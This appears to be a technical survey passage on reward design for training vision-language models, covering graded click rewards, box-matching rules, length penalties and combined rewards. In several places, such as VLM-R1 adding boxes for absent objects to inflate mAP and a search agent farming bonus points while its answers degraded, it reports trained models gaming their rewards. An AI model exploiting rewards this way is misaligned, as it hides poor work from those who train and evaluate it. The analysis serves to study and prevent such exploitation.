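The main argument for graded click rewards concerns groups of attempts in which every click misses. A 20-pixel icon covers about 0.02% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, so a model that doesn't recognise it will almost never hit it by chance. In *UI-AGILE*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that between 19% and 38% of their training examples would have given no signal in the first pass through the data, because every attempt missed.

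Clicks at the centre of the button may also deserve a higher reward, because they leave more room for error. The binary reward gives full marks to a click near the edge, but a slightly different click on a similar screen might miss.

Researchers have tried several formulas for this reward. Below, Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the click to the button's centre, and w and h are the button's width and height.

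Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, use a bell-shaped curve that widens with the button:

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\Delta x^2}{(w/2)^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{(h/2)^2}\right]\right)$$

They add a second term for the overlap between two such curves, one for the predicted box and one for the reference. This term is much more lenient than IoU. A centred box with half the reference box's width and height scores 0.80, while its IoU is 0.25.

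Lian, Wu and colleagues give credit for closeness only to clicks that hit:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{-C d^2} & \text{if the click is inside the button} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{|\Delta x|}{w/2},\; \frac{|\Delta y|}{h/2}\right)$$

Here d is 0 at the centre and 1 anywhere on the edge, and C sets how quickly the extra credit falls.

Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *FDC-Ground*, measure the distance D in pixels and add a bonus for a hit:

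$$R = \left(1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}\right)e^{-0.004D} + 0.5\,[\text{hit}]$$

D_max is the length of the screen's diagonal, and the bracket is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

The formulas can rank the same clicks differently. Suppose the target is an address bar 1,000 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The table sets C to 1 and leaves out the overlap term from *GUI-G²*.

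| Click | Binary | *GUI-G²* | *UI-AGILE* | *FDC-Ground* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the bar | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Inside, 400 pixels to the left | 1 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 0.67 |
| 30 pixels above the centre (a miss) | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 300 pixels above the centre (a miss) | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.26 |

Only the pixel-based formula scores the near miss higher than the correct click on the left, but it is the only one that gives the distant miss a useful score. Tang and colleagues argue that their reward guides the model from any starting position, but when the target is small, the bell curve is almost flat a short distance from it. A click 100 pixels from the centre of a 40-pixel icon gets a reward of about 0.000004.

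The reward formula from *UI-AGILE* doesn't help the model learn when every click misses. To make the task easier without rewarding misses, Lian, Wu and colleagues crop the screenshot to a region that still contains the target and let the model try again, up to four attempts in all.

### What the graded rewards achieved

Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 examples and tested it on ScreenSpot-v2.

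| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 if the centre is inside the button | 87.4% |
| 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | 85.8% |
| Both binary rewards | 86.5% |
| Bell curve, with 0 for every miss | 88.4% |
| Bell curve for hits and misses | 93.3% |

Crediting central clicks alone improved on the hit reward by 1.0 point, and also crediting misses added another 4.9 points. This suggests that most of the gain came from learning from misses.

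In *UI-AGILE*, a reward that was zero for misses still improved a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 10%, and the cropping improved it by 12.4%. If the 10% is a relative gain, it amounts to about 3.4 points of the final 37.9% accuracy. On ScreenSpot-v2, where the untrained model already scored 80.7%, both changes helped only slightly.

Zeng and colleagues report the largest difference. On ScreenSpot, their model scored 74.4% with a binary reward, 85.5% with a reward based on squared distance and 85.9% with their own distance formula, so the choice between the two distance formulas hardly mattered.

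#### Binary runs that ended below the starting point

These large gains are less convincing when measured against the untrained models. Tang and colleagues list their base model at 88.8% on ScreenSpot-v2, above all three of their models trained with binary rewards. The bell-curve reward added 4.5 points over the base model, not 5.9.

The results in *FDC-Ground* are stranger. Training with the binary reward appears to have lowered the score by about 10 points, and training with the paper's distance reward appears to have raised it by only 1.2. These differences assume that the comparison used the 7-billion-parameter model, which Zeng and colleagues list at 84.7% before training. It probably did, since the complete method scored 88.1% in the comparison, close to the 88.3% reported for that model elsewhere in the paper.

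Too few hits can't explain why these models scored worse after training, because a group with no hits doesn't change the model. The cause must be something else, such as an unsuitable setting or a difference in how the researchers tested the untrained model. Binary rewards don't usually lower scores, as the 10.8-point improvement in *GuirlVG* shows.

Another result in *GUI-G²* suggests that the scores are noisy. Tang and colleagues compare their main reward with a variant whose curve has standard deviations of half the button's width and half its height. The paper defines both rewards with the same formula, yet the scores are 93.3% and 91.4%. Either the paper describes the variant incorrectly or repeating the training changed the result by almost 2 points.

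### Removing the push towards missed clicks

A missed click can get a positive advantage, just as a wrong date can when it earns partial credit. If the four clicks on the address bar form a group, the *FDC-Ground* formula gives the near miss an advantage of +0.11 and the correct click on the left an advantage of −0.36.

To avoid this problem, Zeng and colleagues discard such rollouts before the update. In a group with both hits and misses, they keep only hits with positive advantages and misses with negative ones. From these, they use the few with the largest advantages, up to four in their main experiments. In the address-bar example, the click at the centre and the distant miss remain, so the update no longer favours the near miss or discourages the correct click.

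If every click misses, this filter does not apply, so the closest misses can still get positive advantages. Partial credit therefore guides the model until it produces a hit, and after that only hits can gain probability.

Keeping the rollouts with the largest advantages, whether or not they pointed the right way, gave 86.7%. Adding the filter raised this to 88.1%. The gain is modest, but the filter needs no extra labels because the reference box already shows which clicks are right.

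Zeng and colleagues' method also keeps generating clicks until one hits the target or the number of attempts reaches a limit. In a separate test on web screens with a 3-billion-parameter model, raising that limit from 4 to 16 increased accuracy from 72.0% to 76.6%, but training took twice as long. With a limit of 64, accuracy was 74.8%.

### Experiments that found little difference

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, got a different result when they built a family of models with 2 to 235 billion parameters. They write that graded rewards performed about as well as a binary reward for any point inside the box, so they chose the binary reward for its simplicity. The remark is brief and doesn't name the graded formulas they tried, but the group was building models for practical use and had no new reward to promote.

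They also used Qwen3-VL, a newer model than the Qwen2.5-VL in most of the other experiments, and trained it on worked examples of the same task before reinforcement learning. It probably hit the target more often from the start, so there would be fewer groups in which every click missed and only a graded reward could provide a training signal.

In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the reference box covers every correct click. Clicking a checkbox's label often has the same effect as clicking the checkbox, and an online shop may link to a product from both its picture and its name. The usual test rejects any click outside the reference box, even one that does what the instruction asks.

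To find such cases, they had a program click about 1,000 points on each of 94 pages of Gitea, a site for hosting code, and record what happened. They did the same with about 700 points per page in an online shop. When three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters clicked outside the reference box, the click still had the right effect about one time in five on Gitea and one in three in the shop.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with two binary rewards. One rewarded only clicks inside the reference box, and the other also rewarded clicks on any element with the same effect. The table gives the average accuracy over three seeds. The first two tests count any click with the right effect as correct, and the other two count only clicks inside the reference box.

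| Test | Untrained | Reference box only | Any element with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea pages with new layouts | 78.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Online shop | 91.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 75.0% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| Mind2Web | 83.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% |

The more accurate reward made no stable difference because there was almost nothing for it to correct. Only about a fifth of the training examples had an equivalent element, and the model already handled most such cases. On 96 test items with exact duplicates, the untrained model's clicks had the right effect 92% of the time, and every trained model's did 100% of the time.

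This experiment shows how much chance can affect a comparison, though it doesn't test graded rewards. On ScreenSpot-v2, the broader reward was significantly better with one seed and significantly worse with another. Repeating the same training changed accuracy by up to 2.6 points, so the 1.7-point advantage of raw IoU over the pass mark in *GuirlVG* could be chance. The larger gains in *GUI-G²* and *FDC-Ground* probably aren't due to the seed alone, but they are hard to interpret because the binary runs in those papers were weak. Yuan and colleagues also reviewed 29 recent papers that used ScreenSpot-v2 and found that none reported how much results varied between runs.

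### Does the advantage shrink as models improve?

Graded rewards probably help less as models improve, because a better model hits more targets and fewer groups consist entirely of misses. The *MAI-UI* result fits this expectation, as does *UI-AGILE*, where the graded reward helped mainly on the harder test.

The other experiments don't show a clear trend. In *GuirlVG*, the model started at only 72.6%, yet the binary point reward beat raw IoU. The largest reported gains came from models that probably started at 85% or more. In both cases, though, the binary run ended below the untrained model. Differences in training could easily hide any effect of the starting model.

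A model with a higher average score can still miss some targets on every attempt. Zeng and colleagues let the untrained models try each instruction 32 times. The 3-billion-parameter model never hit the target on 27% of instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model never hit it on 22%. A binary reward would give neither model any signal on the instructions it always missed.

So the advantage of partial credit probably shrinks on ordinary screens but may persist for small or unfamiliar targets. Even the *MAI-UI* models, which scored up to 96.5% on ScreenSpot-v2, reached only 67.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without zooming in. Testing this would require training a weaker and a stronger model with each kind of reward, over several seeds, and recording how often every click in a group misses. That rate is likely to predict the value of partial credit better than model size or average accuracy.

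## How do models raise their reward when they must find many objects?

If the instruction is "find every cup", the answer is a list of boxes, and a program must decide which predicted box to compare with which reference box before it can compute IoU. Comparing them in the order listed doesn't work, because a model that boxes two cups perfectly but lists them in the opposite order to the reference would score 0 if the boxes don't overlap. The program therefore needs a matching rule, and that rule determines whether extra boxes raise the reward, lower it or make no difference.

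The simplest rule takes the best predicted box for each of the M objects:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i\; \text{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_j)$$

where the b̂ᵢ are the predicted boxes and the bⱼ are the reference boxes. Suppose an image contains two cups and the model draws ten boxes, two of which fit the cups perfectly. The reward is 1.0, the same as for the two correct boxes alone, because the other eight never enter the formula. A model that is unsure where the cups are can therefore raise its expected reward by drawing more boxes, much as a text model can by listing several answers under containment match.

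F1 over boxes does count the extras. Precision is 2/10 and recall is 2/2, so F1 is 0.33.

Many rewards also use one-to-one matching, in which each predicted box counts for at most one object and each object for at most one box. Matching the closest pair first doesn't always give the highest total IoU. Suppose two overlapping objects, both 100 pixels wide and equally tall, have their left edges at 100 and 150, and the model draws boxes of the same size starting at 70 and 120. The closest pair is the box at 120 and the object at 100, with an IoU of 0.67, but matching them leaves the box at 70 with the object at 150, for an IoU of 0.11 and a total of 0.78. Matching the box at 70 with the object at 100, and the box at 120 with the object at 150, gives 0.54 each, for a total of 1.08. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the matching with the highest total.

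### Why average precision tolerates extra boxes

Researchers usually grade object detectors by average precision. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023) describes it as a measure based on the area under a curve of precision against recall. For one category of object, the calculation works as follows:

1. Sort the predicted boxes by the model's confidence in them.
2. Go down the list. A box is a hit if its IoU with an object that has no hit yet exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it is a miss, so a second box on the same cup is a miss.
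3. After each box, calculate the precision and recall of the list so far.
4. Weight the precision at each hit by the rise in recall, and add up the results.

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k \text{precision}_k\,(\text{recall}_k - \text{recall}_{k-1})$$

Standard software smooths the curve first, which can change the result slightly. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over categories, and usually over several IoU thresholds as well.

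In the example with two cups and ten boxes, average precision is 1.0 if the two correct boxes come first and 0.16 if they come last. If they rank first and fourth, it is 0.75, and the six boxes after the fourth make no difference because recall can't rise further. A wrong box therefore lowers the score only if it ranks above a correct one.

This makes sense for a detector with reliable confidence scores, because users can ignore boxes below a confidence they choose. Language models that write out their boxes as text often have no such scores. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, therefore consider average precision unsuitable for testing them. Average precision has a further problem as a reward, because a model can list its best boxes first and then add guesses without lowering its reward.

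### VLM-R1's redundant boxes

Shen and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained VLM-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model, to detect several kinds of object at once. Each prompt listed descriptions of objects to find. Some matched objects in the image, and one to three came from other training examples. The model had to return a labelled box for every listed object in the image.

With average precision as the reward, the model returned far too many boxes. Some were exact duplicates, and others were for descriptions that matched nothing in the image. Its outputs grew much longer during training, especially without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward remained fairly high even when the detections were poor.

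Shen and colleagues trace much of this to the official software for COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 categories of everyday objects. The software skips any category that has no reference box. Suppose an image contains two dogs and the prompt asks for dogs, cats and umbrellas. If the model draws correct boxes around both dogs but also adds boxes for a nonexistent cat and umbrella, its reward is still 1.0.

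The test also used mAP, but calculated it over the whole set of images. Every category occurs somewhere in that set, so detecting a cat that isn't there lowers the precision for cats. A model could therefore get a high mAP on each training image but a low one in the test.

To discourage the extra boxes, Shen and colleagues multiplied the reward by a length penalty:

$$s = \min\left(1,\; \frac{L_{\text{gt}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right), \qquad R = s \cdot \text{mAP}$$

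L_gt is the number of reference boxes and L_pred is the number of predicted boxes. A model that predicts ten boxes for two cups now gets a reward of at most 0.2. The table compares the trained models on COCO images, excluding categories with more than ten boxes, and on OVDEval, a test with more complex descriptions and misleading negative examples. Precision and recall use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

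| Training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Supervised | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| Average precision at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with length penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Both plain rewards left the model worse than before training, even on the measure they were meant to improve. The extra boxes didn't help it find more objects either, since recall fell slightly. With the penalty, precision and recall both rose well above their starting values. (The paper's text gives the final precision as 57.6, not 67.3, but either figure is higher than before.)

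The gains on OVDEval were uneven. Compared with plain mAP, the penalty raised the score for recognising celebrities from 10.5 to 55.0, but the score for understanding positions only from 39.6 to 42.9. This would make sense if the model trained on plain mAP drew a box for everyone named in the prompt, whether or not they were in the picture.

Shen and colleagues also observed that the model trained with the penalty began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes. But when they trained on COCO images, apparently with the same reward, the model reached an mAP of 12.6, lower than the untrained model's. They suspect that COCO's one-word categories gave the model too little to reason about.

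### One-to-one matching isn't enough

*Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* used an earlier penalty for redundant boxes. To train a model to find as many objects as possible, it rewarded the number of objects found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. In an image of two cups, a model that drew ten boxes and found both cups would earn 2 − 8 × 0.3 = −0.4 if the other eight boxes were duplicates, but 2 if they were all on empty background. Leaving background boxes unpenalized is acceptable for a search tool that shows many candidates, but not for a model that has to identify what is in the picture.

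*VideoSeg-R1* (2025) matches predicted boxes to objects one to one, then divides the number of matches with an IoU above 0.5 by the number of objects or the number of predicted boxes, whichever is larger. Missing and extra boxes both lower the reward. In simple cases, the reward is the same as average precision at 0.5 with Shen and colleagues' penalty. For example, if there is one category and the correct boxes come first, ten boxes that include both cups get a reward of 0.2 under either rule.

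Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, tested what happens without such a penalty. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about documents and to draw boxes around its evidence as it reasoned. For each page, the program pairs boxes one to one and calculates

$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{\text{pairs with IoU above 0.5}}{\text{all pairs}} - \frac{|N - M|}{N}$$

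where N is the number of predicted boxes and M the number of reference boxes. If five nearly identical boxes surround one correct paragraph, only one of them gets a match, so the score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The rule that takes the best box per object would give almost 1.

The table shows the results with and without the second term. TRIG compares the total area of the predicted boxes with that of the reference boxes. According to Lu and colleagues, BBox-DocVQA measures only recall. The last column is the share of BBox-DocVQA questions the model answered correctly.

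| Training | TRIG, IoU | BBox-DocVQA, IoU | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.9 | 48.3 | 69.0% |
| With the length penalty | 46.4 | 51.2 | 76.0% |
| Without it | 10.5 | 72.0 | 34.6% |

One-to-one matching didn't prevent redundant boxes by itself. Without the penalty, each extra box was another chance at a good match, and unmatched boxes didn't lower the reward. Of the three models, this one scored best on recall but by far the worst on the other two measures. Exact copies would not have changed the total area covered, so the low TRIG score suggests that the boxes also spread over irrelevant parts of the page.

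The lists of boxes made the reasoning extremely long, and some responses ended without an answer, even though correct answers had a weight of 0.8 in the total reward and boxes only 0.2. As in Kansal and Jha's experiments, the smaller term may have determined many of the updates.

#### Penalties that are off by default

The 8-billion-parameter version of *MedMO*, a model for medical images, uses a reward with one-to-one matching and optional penalties:

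$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{1}{G}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k - \lambda_{\text{miss}}(G-m) - \lambda_{\text{extra}}(P-m)\right]$$

G is the number of reference boxes, P the number of predicted boxes and m the number of pairs. Each s_k is a pair's score from 0 to 1, based on generalised IoU and the distance between coordinates, and the program limits the result to the same range. Both penalties are 0 by default, so the program doesn't penalise extra boxes unless someone changes those values. *MedMO*'s full reward also includes terms for the number of tags and for overlap, which might discourage extra boxes.

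The pair score s_k is also lenient. In the earlier example of a box around the wrong cup, 200 pixels from the right one, the IoU is 0 but s_k is 0.30. A model that has found only some of the objects can therefore raise its reward by adding boxes almost anywhere.

If an image contains no objects, the box reward is 0.5 whatever the model draws. This is a serious problem in medicine, where many scans are normal, because a model that marks a tumour on a healthy scan gets the same box reward as one that draws nothing.

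After training with this reward, average IoU rose from 8.8 to 13.3 on chest X-rays, from 38.5 to 38.9 on lesions in CT scans and from 54.6 to 55.0 on images of bacteria. The chest X-ray result is still below the 16.4 scored by the general-purpose model that *MedMO* started from. The paper reports neither precision nor the number of boxes for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the model drew too many.

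### Using precision and recall as the reward

Jiang, Huo and colleagues used an F1 reward for Rex-Omni, a 3-billion-parameter model that detects objects. For each object, the program takes the predicted box with the highest IoU. The object's score r_j is that IoU if the label is right, and 0 otherwise. With n objects and m predicted boxes,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j r_j}{n}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j r_j}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\sum_j r_j}{n+m}$$

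Rex-Omni had already trained on 22 million images with labelled boxes. In that training, the model always continued from a correct partial list, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes or decide when its own list should end. It had learned to repeat boxes, and in crowded scenes it sometimes drew one box around the whole picture. Here reinforcement learning removed redundant boxes instead of causing them.

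On VisDrone, a set of aerial traffic images, runs of repeated boxes made up 15.3% of the model's output before reinforcement learning and 0.1% after. F1 rose from 55.6 to 61.6. Deleting the repeated boxes from the earlier model's output raised its score to 62.3, so most of the gain on this test probably came from avoiding repetition. The deletion method used the true number of objects, so it wouldn't work on new images. In another set of crowded images, giant boxes fell from 20.5% to 3.5% of the output.

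The boxes hardly became more precise. On COCO images where both versions had found the right objects, F1 averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 rose only from 63.0 to 63.5. The reward was graded by IoU, but it seems to have helped mainly by teaching the model how many boxes to draw. Jiang, Huo and colleagues didn't compare it with another box reward, so a simpler penalty for extra boxes might have worked as well.

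Their matching rule also leaves a loophole, because one predicted box can count for several objects. Suppose two people stand so close together that their reference boxes have an IoU of 0.8. If the model draws a perfect box around only one of them, that box scores 1 for that person and 0.8 for the other, and the formula gives 2 × 1.8 / 3 = 1.2. Drawing both boxes perfectly gives 1. Leaving one object out earns more whenever two objects of the same kind overlap with an IoU above 0.5. One-to-one matching would reduce the reward for the single box to 0.67.

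### Do the penalties favour a few safe boxes?

A penalty for extra boxes could make a model too cautious. Suppose the model is certain of one object and thinks there may be a second. The table shows how likely the second object must be before drawing a box for it gives a higher expected reward. It also shows the rewards for two answers to an image with two objects. All correct boxes fit perfectly and come before any incorrect ones, and the objects don't overlap.

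| Reward | Both found, ten boxes | One found, one box | Draw the doubtful box above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best box per object | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Average precision with length penalty | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| F1 over boxes | 0.33 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Pair score minus difference in number | 0.20 | 0 | 33% |
| One-to-one matching, no penalties | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |

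Of these rewards, F1 gives the most for a single safe box, but in a picture with ten objects that box would earn only 0.18. None of the rewards gives a model a reason to draw one easy box and ignore clearly visible objects. They differ in how they treat doubtful objects. With a 50% threshold, a model should leave out a lesion that it thinks is 40% likely, although a doctor would probably want to see it. *MedMO*'s separate penalties could lower this threshold. If λ_extra were 0.1 and λ_miss were 0, a model would gain by drawing any lesion it thinks is more than 17% likely.

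Lu and colleagues' formula penalizes missing boxes so strongly that it can reward a model for adding boxes that contain no object. If the model finds one of two objects and stops, it scores 1 − 1 = 0. If it adds a box on empty background, the number of boxes matches the number of objects, one of the two pairs passes, and the score is 0.5. This assumes that the matching also pairs boxes that don't overlap, as it ordinarily does. Shen and colleagues' penalty has a milder version of this problem. A model that has missed a dog can add a box for a cat that isn't there without being penalized, because the total number of boxes still doesn't exceed the number of objects.

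In the experiments that reported both measures, these penalties didn't lower recall. Shen and colleagues warn that their penalty can make a model conservative, and its gains were mostly in precision. For a 32-billion-parameter model, precision on COCO rose from 57.3 to 74.0, while recall rose only from 47.6 to 48.7. Rex-Omni's precision rose from 70.1 to 76.3 and its recall from 66.4 to 68.1. These averages could still hide lower recall on small or partly hidden objects, where a model is most likely to be uncertain.

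## Can exact-match and graded rewards be combined?

Several rewards in the earlier sections already combine the two, such as the one that gives a click 1 point for a hit plus 0.25 times the IoU. These combinations usually aim to keep the learning signal from partial credit while making a right answer worth clearly more than a near miss. Whether this works depends heavily on how the rewards are combined, because GRPO's rescaling can cancel the weights.

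### Adding a pass-or-fail term

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EGM*, train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to draw a box around a described object, with the reward

$$R = \alpha\,\text{IoU} + (1-\alpha)\,[\text{IoU} > 0.5]$$

where α is 0.5 and the bracket is 1 if the box passes. A box with an IoU of 0.49 earns 0.245 and one with 0.51 earns 0.755. Improving a box from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.025.

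Here are the advantages for a group of three boxes.

| IoU | Raw IoU | Pass mark | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.75 | −1.41 | −1.35 |
| 0.51 | −0.66 | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| 0.95 | +1.41 | +0.71 | +1.04 |

The sum favours the box that barely passes, as the pass mark does, but favours the precise box more.

If all the boxes in a group pass, or all fail, the second term adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO's rescaling removes both that amount and the factor α. The advantages are then the same as with raw IoU alone, so the weights matter only in groups with both passes and failures. The sum therefore gives a signal even when every box fails, but it magnifies tiny differences between boxes when they all pass.

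The same holds for text. If half the reward is exact match and half is token F1, a wrong date in a group of completely wrong answers still gets an advantage of +1.73.

The sum changes which answer is best when the model is unsure. In the earlier example, "Lisbon" is right with probability 0.6 and "Porto" with probability 0.4. Under the half-and-half reward, "Lisbon" earns 0.60 on average, while "Lisbon Porto" earns 0.33 because it never matches exactly. With two possible cities, giving exact match a quarter of the weight is enough that listing both never beats naming the more likely one.

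A drawback of the half-and-half reward is that it encourages more guessing. If "July 1776" is correct but lacks the day, adding a day raises the expected reward under F1 alone when that day has a probability above 0.40. Under the half-and-half reward, the cutoff is 0.10.

For boxes, adding a pass mark instead encourages hedging, because a hedged box often passes a mark of 0.5, whereas exact match rejects a hedged answer. In the earlier example of two equally likely boxes 50 pixels apart, choosing one and covering both gave the same average reward under raw IoU. Under Zhan and colleagues' formula, the average reward is 0.58 for choosing one and 0.83 for covering both.

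Zhan and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the RefCOCO tests from 87.8% to 91.4%, above the 90.7% of a related model with 235 billion parameters. But they also trained it on written examples of reasoning. A version without the reasoning reached only 88.6%, so the reward probably wasn't the main cause of the gain.

### Steps and rising thresholds

A stepped reward increases at several thresholds. For example, it could give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 as the IoU passes 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Boxes with IoUs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 get the same reward, so GRPO can't magnify the differences between them. But in a group with two boxes at 0.79 and two at 0.81, the advantages are still −1 and +1, because the rewards are 0.7 and 1.0. The steps remove small differences only when no threshold separates the boxes, and improvement beyond 0.8 earns no extra reward.

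Wang and colleagues applied a related rule to code similarity, with a single cut-off at 0.5 and a graded score above it.

A single threshold can instead rise during training. The table shows the advantages of four boxes at three thresholds.

| IoU | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| 0.55 | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| 0.80 | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
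| 0.92 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 |

*One RL to See Them All* solved the problems of fixed thresholds by rewarding any box roughly in the right place early in training and only precise boxes later.

If the threshold rises too early, groups without a signal reappear, so a sensible schedule would follow the pass rate instead of a fixed number of steps. The final threshold also needs a limit, because hand-drawn references are rarely accurate to half a pixel. On a box 100 pixels wide, a sideways error of that size lowers the IoU to 0.99.

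### Extra credit only for right answers

Both parts of the box rewards above depend on IoU, so a box with a higher IoU never gets a lower reward. Adding two rewards is riskier when they measure different things.

For example, Verma's five-part reward for a search agent combined F1 with a bonus for using the retrieved text and penalties for bad searches. If four rollouts all give wrong answers but two earn a bonus of 0.2 for using the text, those two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. These advantages are as large as if two answers had been right and two wrong.

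By about step 1,000, the agent's score for using retrieved text had reached roughly 88%, but its answers had got worse. Training then broke down around step 1,302, with very long, truncated outputs. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse by step 1,416. Verma concludes that the structure of the reward was at fault, because wrong answers could still earn points even if the weights were changed.

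The remedy was to multiply the extra points by a gate that depends on F1:

$$R = F_1 + g\,B, \qquad g = \frac{F_1}{1+e^{-F_1}}$$

B is the bonus minus the penalties. The gate g is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. If the four wrong answers in the example share no word with the reference, they now all earn 0, so the group has no effect on the model.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploitation. In a separate comparison, a run without the gate kept going but got worse, and a run with a constant gate did worst of the variants tested. The summary of these runs describes how they turned out but doesn't include accuracy figures. The gate may have repaired the reward, but the finished 4-billion-parameter agent wasn't especially accurate. It averaged 28.2% exact match on six question sets, below the 33.9% of the published 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent.

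The gate is also only as reliable as F1. A wrong date with an F1 of 0.67 gives a gate value of 0.44, so the rollout gets 60% of the extra points that a right answer would get. Because the gate also applies to the penalties, an agent that repeats a search ten times and then gives a completely wrong answer loses no points for the searches.

In practice, a smooth gate gives partly right answers some of the extra points. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that can't be why it works, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. Verma also warns that on very hard tasks, where F1 is nearly always 0, the gate stays closed and the extra terms provide no training signal.

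#### A penalty that applies only to perfect answers

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate to stop search agents from searching too much. When the researchers trained an agent on answer quality alone, it searched on nearly every question by step 50. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. A fixed penalty on searches lowered accuracy, and training collapsed around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed.

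Their reward is

$$R = F_1 - [F_1 = 1]\;\alpha\,\max(0,\; N - N_0)$$

where N is the number of searches, α sets the size of the penalty and N₀ is the number allowed. To set N₀, they sample some rollouts with search and some without:

- If enough rollouts answer correctly without searching, N₀ is 0.
- If rollouts succeed only with search, N₀ is the smallest number of searches in any correct rollout.
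- Otherwise, there is no penalty.

The allowance changes as the model learns. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

This gate exempts wrong answers from the penalty, so an agent that hasn't found the answer has no reason to stop looking. But it also exempts nearly right answers. Suppose α is 0.1, the allowance is one search and the agent makes four. "Alexander Graham Bell" earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.70, while "Graham Bell" earns its full F1 of 0.80 because the penalty applies only when F1 is 1. The agent therefore earns more by leaving out the first name. A designer can avoid this by capping the total penalty below the F1 gap between a perfect answer and the best imperfect one, which is 0.20 here.

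Tang and colleagues train on F1 alone until accuracy on validation questions stops improving, and only then add the penalty. Their 3-billion-parameter agent answered 45.8% of questions correctly with 1.13 searches on average, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. Their 7-billion-parameter agent reached 48.7% with 0.97 searches. The competing method HiPRAG was slightly more accurate at 49.8% but averaged 2.19 searches. These figures compare complete training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the gate.

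#### Multiplying all the parts

In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) more directly compared a product of scores with an average. They trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to decide whether a question needs reasoning, reason if so, and then answer. Each of the three parts gets a score between 0 and 1. If the model makes the right decision and reasons perfectly but answers wrongly, the average is 0.67 and the product is 0.

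The product scored higher on all three tests reported, with 49.4% against 46.1% on MathVision, 63.8% against 60.7% on LogicVista, and 66.1% against 63.8% on MMMU. These results support the case against independent bonuses, though the paper doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

Multiplying scores also makes nonzero rewards rarer. If a rollout has an independent 50% chance of getting a nonzero score on each of three parts, it gets a nonzero reward only 12.5% of the time, and in 34% of groups of eight, every rollout gets 0. A right answer also gets 0 if the model reasoned about a question labelled as simple. Shu and colleagues made nonzero rewards more common by training on worked examples beforehand and removing trivial or unsolvable questions.

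Multiplying a pass-or-fail score by a graded one can also combine them without rewarding failures. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two replies shows more empathy. They multiplied a verdict score (1 if correct, 0 if not) by a score for the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy on held-out examples eventually fell when they used the verdict score alone, but it kept improving with the product because the reasoning score separated well-reasoned correct verdicts from lucky ones.

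### Rounding a judge's score to 0 or 1

Discarding partial credit can help when a language model scores the answers. Shu and colleagues had a large model judge whether each rollout's reasoning was logical, factually grounded and consistent with its answer. They compared letting the judge give any score between 0 and 1 with limiting it to yes or no.

| Judge's scores | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
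|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 47.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 49.6% | 63.8% | 66.1% |

The reasoning reward was still graded because it averaged the three verdicts, giving 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The experiment suggests that asking a judge several yes-or-no questions works better than asking for a fine-grained score, but it doesn't show that a single yes-or-no question is best.

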